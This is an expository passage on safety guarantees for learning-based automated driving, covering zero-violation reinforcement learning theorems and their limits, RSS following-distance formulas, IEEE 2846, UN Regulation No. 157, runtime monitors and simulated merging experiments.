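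The software learns about danger only from the costs it records. The proofs allow for random errors in those costs that average out to zero, but not for hazards that the sensors consistently miss. If the car registers only three quarters of its close calls, a policy with a true cost of 24 will appear to have a cost of 18, and more data will reduce the estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

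The cost of each step is also capped at 1, so a collision can add no more to the total than one step spent slightly too close to a lorry. Designers can get around this by also assigning a cost of 1 to every step that remains after a crash, which gives a crash halfway through the merge a cost of 50. But a policy with no other close calls could then crash halfway through 40% of its merges and still meet the budget of 20.

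Episodes have to be independent draws from the same distribution. A developer learns much less from a thousand merges on one foggy evening than from a thousand spread over a year, but the algorithm's confidence radius shrinks by the same amount in both cases. A test fleet could avoid much of this problem by choosing its times and slip roads at random, but private owners wouldn't do this because they drive the same road to work every morning.

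The assumption that other drivers do not adapt is harder to defend. Suppose the driver behind closes the gap in 10% of the first 9,000 merges. Local drivers then notice that the car always backs off, and the share rises to 30%. After another 1,000 merges, the software's estimate is 12%. Yu and colleagues' formula gives a confidence radius of about six percentage points (for the problem size used below and a million planned episodes), so the true figure of 30% is well outside the range. A safety performance indicator could reveal the change, and the developer could then discard the old data, but the proof doesn't cover an algorithm that discards data.

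### A 1% chance of failure and a rare event

Yu and colleagues prove that DOPE+, the algorithm behind the 2024 bound, achieves zero violation with probability at least 1 − 14δ, rather than 1 − δ. A δ of 0.01 therefore guarantees a probability of only 86%. To reach 99%, the developer has to set δ to about 0.0007.

Even an overall failure probability of 1% is large compared with an acceptance criterion for rare events. Suppose the budget is set to a criterion of one collision in two million merges. The theorem sets no limit on crashes in a run where the guarantee fails, so before training it shows only that the probability of a collision in a particular merge is at most 1% plus one in two million, or about 20,000 times the criterion.

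The acceptance criterion is also a rate, so it allows twice as many collisions in twice as many merges, whereas the theorem's failure probability covers the whole run.

Because δ appears inside a logarithm, cutting the overall failure probability from 1% to one in two million would increase the confidence radius by only about 13%. But the smaller probability is valid only if the theorem's assumptions are true. If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the sensors miss some kind of vehicle, that chance is 20,000 times larger than the new failure probability, and no choice of δ reduces it.

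### How many merges the bound asks for

Now suppose every assumption holds. The merge has 10,000 states, only enough for four measurements with ten intervals each. It has 5 actions and 100 steps, and the budget and baseline cost are still 20 and 10. Each step earns a reward of up to 1, so an average regret of 1 per episode is 1% of the maximum reward.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound in Yu and colleagues' abstract gives an average regret of

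H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / ((d − d₀) · K) = 10⁵ · 10⁴ · √5 / (10 · √K) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁸ / √K

This falls to 1 when K is 5 × 10¹⁶. A million cars that each merged ten times a day would need almost 14 million years to reach that number. The full theorem also has a term that the abstract omits, H⁵S³A/(d − d₀)², which does not grow with K. Here it is 5 × 10²⁰, so K would have to be about 10,000 times larger.

These numbers are rough estimates of an upper bound, not a forecast for a real merge. The bound has to hold for the hardest possible problem of a given size, and a real merge is likely to be much more regular. Many of the 10,000 states will hardly ever occur, and every inequality in the proof may make the bound somewhat looser. However, the estimates leave out constants and logarithms, which could make the true bound larger.

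The lower bound for this setting, again without constants, corresponds to 5 × 10¹⁰ episodes, so no algorithm could do much better on the hardest problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves a bound that corresponds to 5 × 10¹² episodes if the safest available policy has a cost of 10. The algorithm then returns a policy that is within the budget and at most 1 below the best possible reward. This guarantee covers only the returned policy, so the car may exceed the budget while it learns.

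OptPess-LP, the 2021 algorithm, has an explicit rule for when to stop repeating the baseline, which makes it possible to forecast the number of baseline merges. With a δ of 0.01 and 10¹⁷ planned episodes, the rule requires about 3 × 10¹⁶ merges, even if the car passes through the same states every time.

Yu and colleagues' formula for the number of baseline episodes gives 5 × 10¹² merges in this example. If a stricter budget allowed only one collision in two million merges, the gap could be no larger than one in two million, and the estimate would rise to at least 2 × 10²⁷ merges.

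### Two attempts to argue that reinforcement learning is safe

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, drew up an outline of a safety argument. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. They support it with four claims about how the system changes as it learns:

- It is currently in a safe configuration.
- It can change to a new configuration safely.
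- If it can't do that, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The paper does not develop the first of its four claims and treats the evidence for the other three as out of scope, so it is a plan for a safety case rather than a finished one.

A zero-violation theorem would fit best under the second claim. Bragg and Habli require that a change made in response to a reward or a cost should not introduce any new hazardous behaviour. The theorem covers every change of policy, but it limits only the total expected cost. A new policy might sometimes drive on the hard shoulder, which the baseline never did, and still stay within the cost budget by keeping longer gaps elsewhere. The theorem would therefore support a weaker claim than the one in the outline.

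Bragg and Habli also worried that strict limits on learning could prevent the software from finding the safest action. Optimistic-pessimistic algorithms partly address this by letting the software try unfamiliar actions as long as there is room in the budget. Bragg and Habli suggested training the software in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt, although they recognised that it would differ from the real environment.

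Imrie and colleagues offered a more practical method in 2025. AMLAS is an existing process for building safety arguments about machine learning components, and their version for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

1. **Scoping:** engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. **Requirements:** they translate these into a form that the developers can work with.
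3. **Data management:** they write a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers may not see.
4. **Model learning:** the developers choose the reward function, train the policy and test it.
5. **Verification:** the independent team tests the result.
6. **Deployment:** engineers integrate the policy into the vehicle and log its errors.

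If a requirement fails at any stage, the engineers return to an earlier one.

The case study was a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The policy was a neural network that turned 48 range-sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels. The initial plan was to train it for 500 episodes. The developers ran 1,000 test missions. The verification team ran 500, plus another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The verification team also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified probability model, which it analysed with model-checking software.

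| | Requirement | Developers' tests | General verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the third stage, so the vehicle never reached deployment. These failures are a good argument for targeted tests, because the overall averages did not reveal the problem. The success rates are less conclusive than they look. With 1,000 missions the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 60.2% does not establish that the true rate is above 60%, and the 57.6% from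 250 missions could also have fallen below 60% by chance.

The vehicle was required not to stay in an unsafe zone for more than 20 time steps, but the teams compared this limit with an average over all missions. Many missions could go well over 20 steps and still give an average of 15.94. A budget on expected cost has the same weakness because it also limits only an average.

The published formulas also contain two errors. One formula swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. Another has a sign error that turns the penalties into bonuses. Judging by the results, the software probably used the intended versions, but a theorem would not have caught such mistakes.

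Imrie and colleagues mention constrained Markov decision processes as one way to signal violations to the software, but their case study used penalties in the reward instead. Their evidence included no bound on violations during learning, and the problem, with 48 continuous inputs, was far too large for a theorem about table-based learning. Imrie and colleagues also describe a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar and colleagues for a learned component on a physical test vehicle, the Quanser QCar. That safety case applied three of the original AMLAS stages to an existing component.

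### Evidence about training

In AMLAS-RL, a theorem would belong in the fourth stage, with the records of how the developers trained the policy. In *A Scalable Framework*, it would come under "Method", one of six factors that the developer examines at each point in the vehicle's life. That template covers building a component under requirements engineering, not in a separate branch, so a developer would probably have to add a claim specifically about training.

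A safety case could claim that, with 99% probability, every policy used in training had an expected cost within the budget. If the training took place in a simulator, this provides little evidence about danger to people. But the guarantee includes the last policy, which the manufacturer could freeze and install in the car. If the training conditions match the road, the guarantee also applies to the finished car.

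Once the policy is fixed, the developer can support the same claim much more simply by measuring the policy in the same way as the baseline. An average cost of 15 or less over 921 independent merges would show with 99% confidence that the expected cost is at most 20. This test still needs accurate costs and representative traffic, but an assessor should generally prefer it to the theorem because it doesn't need a list of states, a safe baseline or any particular learning algorithm.

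### Limiting risk during road trials

A theorem may be more useful when the software learns on public roads. Testing can reveal how a policy behaves only after the car has driven with it, whereas a zero-violation guarantee applies to each new policy in advance. If every new policy required 921 test merges, a car that changed its policy after each merge would spend nearly all its time on tests, and those tests would expose other people to unproven policies.

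The number of merges needed is less of an obstacle if the software has very little to learn. Suppose a conventional program drives the car and the software only chooses one of five minimum gaps before each merge. Each merge is then one step with one state. Kitamura and colleagues prove zero violation for one-step problems like this before moving on to longer episodes. If the budget and the baseline are still 20% and 10% of the maximum cost, the rule in OptPess-LP lets the software start trying other gaps after about 33,000 merges, which a test fleet making 5,000 merges a day would complete in a week.

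A developer could cite the theorem in the safety case for such a trial as a reason to expect no more than a certain average number of close calls. The developer would still need to support the assumptions about recorded costs, independent episodes and other drivers. Local drivers might not change their habits much in a week, but the trial would have to run longer than that to be useful.

The guarantee would not protect anyone in a particular merge. Wagner and Carlan note that road trials usually rely on safety drivers who have a dependable way to take over that is separate from the automated system. They also describe fault trees, which show how several causes can combine into an accident and can assign each cause a share of the permitted risk. The theorem could supply the figure for close calls caused by the policy, which the developer would combine with the chance that the safety driver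 reacts too late.

Simply multiplying the two would be wrong, because they may not be independent. A driver who has had nothing to do for a thousand merges may well react more slowly in the next one. Takeovers also affect what the software learns. When the safety driver brakes, the cost that the software's own choice would have incurred is never recorded, so the recorded costs describe the car and the driver together. The developer could discourage reliance on the driver by assigning a high cost to every takeover. Otherwise, a policy might stay within its cost budget only because the driver keeps intervening, and the guarantee would no longer apply once the driver left the car.

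## Formal guarantees that vehicle standards and car makers have adopted

Zero-violation theorems limit the average cost of a policy while it learns. The mathematics adopted in vehicle standards and regulations instead limits what a car may do at each moment, however its software chooses manoeuvres. Part of this mathematics goes back to a reinforcement learning paper that argued for keeping safety out of the learning process.

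### Why a large enough penalty is too noisy

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) considered a car that learns to overtake. An episode without an accident earns a total reward between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. An accident probability of p reduces the expected reward by p × r.

Suppose an aggressive policy completes more overtakes, which adds 0.1 to its average reward, but crashes once in every thousand attempts. If the crash penalty r is 50, crashes lower the average reward by only 0.05, so the software learns to drive aggressively. The penalty has to be above 100 to deter this. Rarer accidents require larger penalties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted accident probabilities of around one in a billion, which would require an r far greater than a billion.

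But the variance of the total reward is then roughly p × r². With p at one in a billion and r at ten billion, the variance is 100 billion and the standard deviation is over 300,000. The software would need about ten trillion episodes to estimate its average reward with a standard error of 0.1. The paper uses a *policy gradient* method, which uses a batch of episodes to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the average reward. Almost every batch would contain no accident, and so no information about how to avoid one, while the rare batch with an accident would produce a very large correction to the policy.

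A common way to reduce such noise is to subtract a reference value from the reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the reference value would be just as hard to estimate. They also note that the software would need 1/p episodes on average to see a single accident. A constrained Markov decision process avoids the huge penalty by counting accidents separately from the reward, but it does not make them more frequent. The designers of the merging car addressed this by penalizing close calls, which happen often enough to learn from.

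### Learned desires and fixed constraints

The 2016 paper splits the driving policy into two parts. A set of neural networks learns the *Desires*: how fast the car should go, where on the road it should be, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A conventional program then plans the trajectory for the next second. It follows the desires as closely as it can within hard constraints, such as staying on the road and not coming close to where another vehicle is about to be. If the networks favour a gap that is too small, the planner chooses the best trajectory the constraints allow.

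Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this approach on a *double merge*, where traffic arrives from two sides and some drivers on each side must cross to the other. The networks were first trained to imitate human drivers. Two groups of simulated cars then took turns learning for ten rounds, while the group that wasn't learning served as traffic. The researchers refer to videos but give no accident figures. They call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because the software and data were proprietary.

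The hard constraints also depended on predictions of where other vehicles would go. If the driver behind unexpectedly sped up, the car could crash on a trajectory that met every constraint. A year later the same researchers published a model that relies instead on limits on how hard other drivers might brake or accelerate.

### The safe following distance in RSS

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving, at the driving technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They thought that society would accept about one fatal accident per billion hours from automated cars, a thousandth of the human rate. Demonstrating that rate statistically would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and developers would have to repeat the driving after any change to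 the planning software.

RSS turns the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. Mathematically, the first rule is the simplest. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = max{0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B}

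Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

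| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ρ | Rear car's travel during the response time at its current speed | 15 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if it accelerates during that time | 0.25 m |
| (v₁ + aρ)²/2b | Its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, 31 m/s | 120.1 m |
| v₂²/2B | Front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 56.25 m |
| d | Minimum safe distance | 79.1 m |

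This is a gap of about 2.6 seconds, much of which comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. If the rear car is sure to brake at 6 m/s², the distance falls to 39 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger B makes the assumption more likely to hold, but also makes the car so defensive that it obstructs traffic.

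The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction, which means that each safe moment leads to the next one:

1. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is at least d.
2. While the gap stays at or above d, there is no collision.
3. If the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate by at most a for ρ seconds and must then brake by at least b. The gap was still safe just before, so even if the front car brakes as hard as it can, both cars stop without touching.
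4. The rear car keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must wait for a safe gap. Either way, the argument returns to step 2.

The gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so the formula only has to cover those two moments. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car, which brakes harder, is slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

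This guarantee holds at every moment, rather than with some probability or on average over episodes, provided that both cars meet its conditions. The front car must never brake harder than B or reverse. The rear car must measure the gap and speeds correctly, respond within ρ seconds and achieve a braking rate of b. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to 119 metres, and a car that keeps only 79 metres may crash.

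### Changing lanes and merging under RSS

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate sideways towards each other during the response time and then brake until they stop moving sideways. Suppose one car moves sideways at 1 m/s towards another that is keeping its lane. With illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for the response time, 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration, 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking and 10 centimetres for the final margin, the safe distance is about 1.4 metres.

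A situation is dangerous when both distances are unsafe, and the required response depends on which of them became unsafe last. A car that closes in from behind must brake, and one that drifts across from the next lane must stop drifting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a road with parallel lanes responds in this way, there are no collisions. Each car can work out the required response to every other car separately and then follow the strictest. If another driver fails to respond, the car must also take evasive action, as long as this doesn't conflict with its required response to anyone else.

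Merging is harder because the two roads point in different directions. A car's duty towards a vehicle on one road may be to go straight on, while its duty towards a vehicle on the other is to follow a curve. RSS resolves such conflicts by giving one road priority. A car without priority may still enter if the car with priority can stop in time. Without this exception, a merging car could wait forever in dense traffic.

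RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident, a standard close to the collision requirement in the draft of GTR 26. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane with traffic on all sides cannot avoid a collision if another car steers into it.

### From RSS to IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values in the formula, because these values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, took RSS to the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's announcement, *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, the IEEE would use RSS as the starting point for a mathematical model for a vehicle's decisions, and would also produce a test method and tools for checking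 whether a vehicle conformed.

The project became less ambitious. By mid-2020, according to IEEE's *March - June 2020 Status Report* (2020), it covered a minimum set of assumptions, methods for verifying conformance and one example of a conforming model. In the final standard, published in April 2022, only the assumptions are mandatory. The rest is guidance, including a list of attributes that various safety models share. According to IEEE slides (2022), the standard does not define pass/fail criteria for any scenario.

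The standard does specify which properties of other road users a developer must make assumptions about. Its closest scenario to the merging car is driving between a leading and a trailing vehicle. There, the developer must assume the trailing vehicle's maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time, which correspond to a, b and ρ in RSS. Other scenarios include oncoming traffic, pedestrians crossing the road, and junctions with a blocked view. The assumptions must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

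The slides give these limits as symbols without numbers, so developers could choose different values. Assuming that the driver behind responds within 2.5 seconds instead of one adds at least 45 metres to the gap needed at 30 m/s. IEEE (2024) has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives numerical limits for four of the scenarios from traffic data, but leaves motorways to later work. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that IEEE 2846 does not specify how the operational design domain should affect the assumptions. A car designed for snow, for example, would presumably need to allow for other drivers braking less effectively.

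The standard also leaves the automated car's own behaviour to the developer. The IEEE working group's page excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer may offer a proof but does not have to, because formal methods are one of seven suggested ways to check that a model uses the assumptions. The others include simulation, test tracks and road tests.

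Intel's Jack Weast stepped down as chair of the working group in 2022, and Waymo's Francesca Favaro took over as acting chair, according to IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022). The eight voting members in IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) include Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, but neither Intel nor Mobileye. In May the group published an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that covers more scenarios and road users.

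### The formulas in UN Regulation No. 157

Safety formulas have their clearest legal force in UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping systems. R157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*).

For speeds up to 60 km/h, the text published by UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front. The gap rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. With the values from the earlier example, RSS would require 30.2 metres at that speed. RSS requires more because it allows for acceleration during the response time. Without that allowance, it would require 25.7 metres. Above 60 km/h, the car must follow the rules of the country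 it is in.

R157 also defines when the car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in. If the vehicle is slower and keeps its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the second for a delay before braking starts. At a difference of 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The regulation measures this when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking.

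An automated car changing lane should not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3 m/s², assuming that vehicle starts braking 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins (provided the automated car had already detected it). If the automated car moves over at 25 m/s in front of a car doing 30 m/s, the approaching car closes 2 metres before it brakes and another 4.2 metres while it slows down. The automated car must therefore leave 6.2 metres plus a minimum remaining gap. This rule is directly relevant to merging, but it relies on an assumption about another driver's response that no manufacturer can prove.

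An annex provides two models of a competent and careful driver, which authorities can use to decide whether a collision was preventable. In the first model, the driver notices a vehicle cutting in once it has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A driver closing on the other vehicle at 10 m/s gets 11.5 metres closer before starting to brake. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

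The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model, in which the driver anticipates a conflict and brakes in proportion to the risk. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its parameters, which include a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². The driver assumes that the other vehicle can brake at up to 7 m/s² and aims to stop at least 2 metres behind it.

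For a car at 30 m/s and a vehicle that cuts in at 25 m/s, the rules produce very different distances:

| Rule | Meaning of the distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| R157 cut-in formula | The car must avoid a crash if the gap is any larger | 3.8 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Gentle braking can start below this gap | a little over 90 m |
| RSS, with the earlier values | The gap is unsafe below this distance | 96 m |

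The R157 formula assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, while the other two models allow for it to brake hard straight after cutting in. The 3.8 metres is also the gap above which a crash counts as the automated car's failure, not a recommended gap. Under RSS, a driver who cut in with a gap of less than 96 metres would be at fault, although the automated car would still have to avoid the crash if it could.

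Researchers disagree about how good the driver models are. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) reports that the Fuzzy Safety Model was better than RSS and two R157 models at distinguishing preventable from unpreventable situations in real traffic data. It criticises the other three models for allowing only full braking or no reaction. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) describes R157's careful human driver model as overly conservative, often braking early even when the speeds are similar. Each paper promotes its own model, so neither comparison is entirely neutral.

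Manufacturers present documentation to a technical service, which also tests the car. They do not have to prove mathematically that their cars meet these rules. The formulas are the standard for judging the car, but the evidence is still mostly empirical.

### Safety Force Field and reachability checks

Nvidia's Safety Force Field gives each road user a *safety procedure*, such as braking to a stop, and aims to keep vehicles out of positions where these procedures would no longer prevent a collision. A Safety Force Field sample program in Nvidia's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* plots every combination of steering angle and acceleration, with safe combinations in green and unsafe ones in red. The program then sets limits on steering and acceleration and displays the car's command before and after applying them.

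A *reachability check* calculates every position that another vehicle could reach within assumed physical limits, and rejects any plan that would put the car in one of those positions at the same time. For example, a lorry at 25 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s² will be between 34 and 54 metres further on after two seconds, and between 39 and 116 metres after four. The check works at junctions and on curved roads without a separate formula for each, but the blocked area grows quickly the further ahead the check extends. Developers therefore usually check a short plan that ends in a safe manoeuvre, such as a stop, and repeat the check every fraction of a second.

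RSS uses a simple case of the same idea to set the following distance. The calculation is also based on the worst that the front car could do, but it reduces the result to one number.

### Which of these production cars use

R157's formulas apply by law to every lane keeping system approved under the regulation, so they affect cars on sale. There is weaker evidence that the other methods do. Nvidia's documentation and sample program show that the company provides Safety Force Field to developers, but not that any production car uses it. Mobileye's 2017 paper describes a design meant for millions of cars but does not report on any that customers were driving.

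Companies that take part in IEEE 2846 do not necessarily follow it either. The standard has no conformity assessment, so a manufacturer cannot point to an official test that its car has passed. R157 does not require a reachability check, although a manufacturer could use one to comply. In January 2022 the IEEE working group found only two assumptions about braking in existing regulations. German rules let a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and R157 treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. With the German figure, the RSS distance in the earlier example would be 90 metres instead of 79.

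### How a monitor limits a learned planner

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks each planned manoeuvre and replaces it if it breaks a rule. IEEE's slides give the example of a trajectory monitor that checks a trajectory planner's output against the assumptions of a safety model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, cites earlier work on the *simplex architecture*, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one is about to act unsafely.

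Suppose a learned policy selects a merge 60 metres behind a lorry, with both vehicles at 30 m/s. The monitor calculates a safe distance of 79 metres and rejects the manoeuvre. If the car later follows the lorry too closely, the monitor brakes. The car therefore satisfies the conditions of the RSS proof whatever the neural network outputs, and nobody has to prove anything about the network. The monitor also works while the policy is still learning, and researchers have tested learned policies with such monitors in simulation.

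The monitor needs a fallback that is still possible when it intervenes. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 112.5 metres to stop, so on a slip road the monitor has to start braking at least that far from the end. The car may then be stationary at the end of the slip road, which satisfies the following-distance rule but makes merging much harder. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of fallbacks that work in principle but not in a given situation, for instance because something blocks the hard shoulder. It proposes rating a fallback both as designed and as achieved in tests, and recording the difference in the safety case.

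The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. If the radar reports 85 metres when the real gap is 70, the monitor will let the car carry on. Engineers could subtract 15 metres from every reading, but that assumes the error never exceeds 15 metres. No margin helps if the sensors miss the lorry altogether.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using independent sensing systems to reduce the testing needed. If each of two systems makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours and the errors are independent, both will be wrong at the same time about once in a billion hours. They estimated that developers could therefore validate sensing with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. But heavy rain or a dirty windscreen can affect several sensors at once, so developers need evidence that the errors are independent as well as an error rate for each system.

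### Proving the monitor's code correct

The monitor's own software also has to be checked. One method is *formal verification*, which means proving that a program meets its specification for every possible input. ISO 26262 has long listed it among the methods for conventional software. Part 6 recommends it at ASIL C and D for checking the design and code of software units, but doesn't give it the stronger rating of "highly recommended" at any level, so most developers can rely on inspections, static analysis and tests instead.

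An RSS monitor is much better suited to formal verification than a neural network. Its specification fits in one sentence: if the gap is below d and the response time has passed, the car must brake by at least b. The program is also short enough for an engineer to read. The monitor therefore avoids both obstacles that Salay and Czarnecki found for machine learning.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the RSS rules along a lane do not collide. The proof carries over to Python code that the tools generate from the model, and further monitors check whether a simulation agrees with the model. However, the proof covers only movement along the road, so a merge would need a further proof. It also takes the braking limits as given, so a monitor can be proved correct even if the developer chose a B that is too low.

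### Criticisms of RSS

RSS can be too cautious for busy roads. To merge at 30 m/s, a car needs a safe distance to the vehicle ahead and must leave one for the vehicle behind. With the earlier values, but a response time of one second for the human driver behind, these distances are 79 and 103 metres. The car therefore needs a gap of 182 metres plus its own length, but traffic with two-second gaps leaves only 60 metres. If the merging car and the car behind it could both be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the total would fall to 99 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the parameters can differ by road condition and between robotic and human drivers, and that regulators should choose reasonable values. This is fair in principle, but IEEE 2846 did not settle the values.

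The criticism that RSS brakes either fully or not at all is less serious, because the model sets only a minimum response to danger and a planner can slow down gently beforehand. In the 2016 design, the learned part was responsible for comfort and could have learned to do this. The criticism would matter more if an authority used RSS as its model of a careful driver, because the authority might excuse a crash that a person could have prevented by slowing down earlier.

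*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original paper describes motion with equations but does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can systematically derive their consequences. It proposes stating the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* later answered part of the objection with its computer-checked proof.

A more serious problem is that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that conforming cars from different companies are safe together, as *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out. Suppose one car stays 79 metres behind another because it assumes that other cars brake at no more than 8 m/s², but the car in front can brake at 10 m/s². Both cars could conform, since the standard does not limit a car's own braking, but the distance is 11 metres too short. RSS avoids this problem by forbidding the front car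 to brake harder than the assumed maximum, B, while the car behind is too close. This protects the car behind, but it could prevent the front car from braking as hard as it can when a child runs into the road.

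## Experiments with safe reinforcement learning in driving

Researchers usually test learned driving policies in simulators and count collisions. Few of the algorithms they test have a proven limit on constraint violations, and most algorithms with such a limit have never controlled a vehicle.

### A budget and a filter in a simulated merge

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used both a safety budget and a filter in training a car to merge. The merge zone in the simulator, highway-env, was 70 metres long. Twice a second, the policy chose whether to change lane, accelerate, slow down or hold speed. Training took 500,000 steps. To enforce the budget, the software raised the weight on the cost whenever the expected cost was too high.

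The filter predicted where each action would take the car and replaced risky ones. If a lane change seemed likely to end in a collision, for example, the car slowed down instead. In the densest traffic, 400 test merges per version gave these results:

| Version | Collision rate | Average cost | Average merge time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget or filter | 1.0% | 0.44 | 11.59 s |
| Budget | 0.3% | 0.23 | 12.08 s |
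| Budget and filter | 1.0% | 0.02 | 12.33 s |
| Budget, filter and longer look-ahead in learning | 0.3% | 0.02 | 11.87 s |
| Conventional planner | 1.2% | not given | 10.44 s |

When the researchers added the filter to the budget, the average cost fell by about 90%, but the number of collisions rose from about one to about four. Numbers this small can easily differ by chance, so this is only weak evidence that the filter did harm. But it shows that the cost can fall sharply without a visible drop in collisions, which matters because the theorems bound only the cost.

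Across all three traffic densities, the complete version had about five collisions in 1,200 merges, compared with nine for the version without a budget or filter and 20 for the conventional planner. Only the difference from the conventional planner is too large to be explained by chance. The complete version's merges took 1.0 to 1.4 seconds longer than the conventional planner's and at most 0.3 seconds longer than the unconstrained version's. Li and colleagues did not report comfort separately, but they allowed braking at up to half the acceleration of gravity, just under the threshold for an emergency manoeuvre in UN Regulation No. 157.

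One proof for the method shows that replacing an unsafe action with a safe one lowers the expected cost, but it assumes that the replacement also leads to lower costs at every later step, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A second proof shows that the weight on the cost settles near its best value. Neither proof guarantees a limit on violations during training. The filter also assumes that other vehicles keep their speed, and it doesn't check whether slowing down is safe when another vehicle is close behind.

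Some filters have stronger proofs. Wang and Althoff combined reinforcement learning with a reachability check and tested the combination in numerical experiments. As with an RSS monitor, the safety guarantee comes from the check, not the learned policy.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning*, Bosch engineer Mirzarazi (2024) also tested a filter in highway-env. The thesis also covers ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, but in a chapter on neural networks that classify objects. The chapters on reinforcement learning have their own safety measures.

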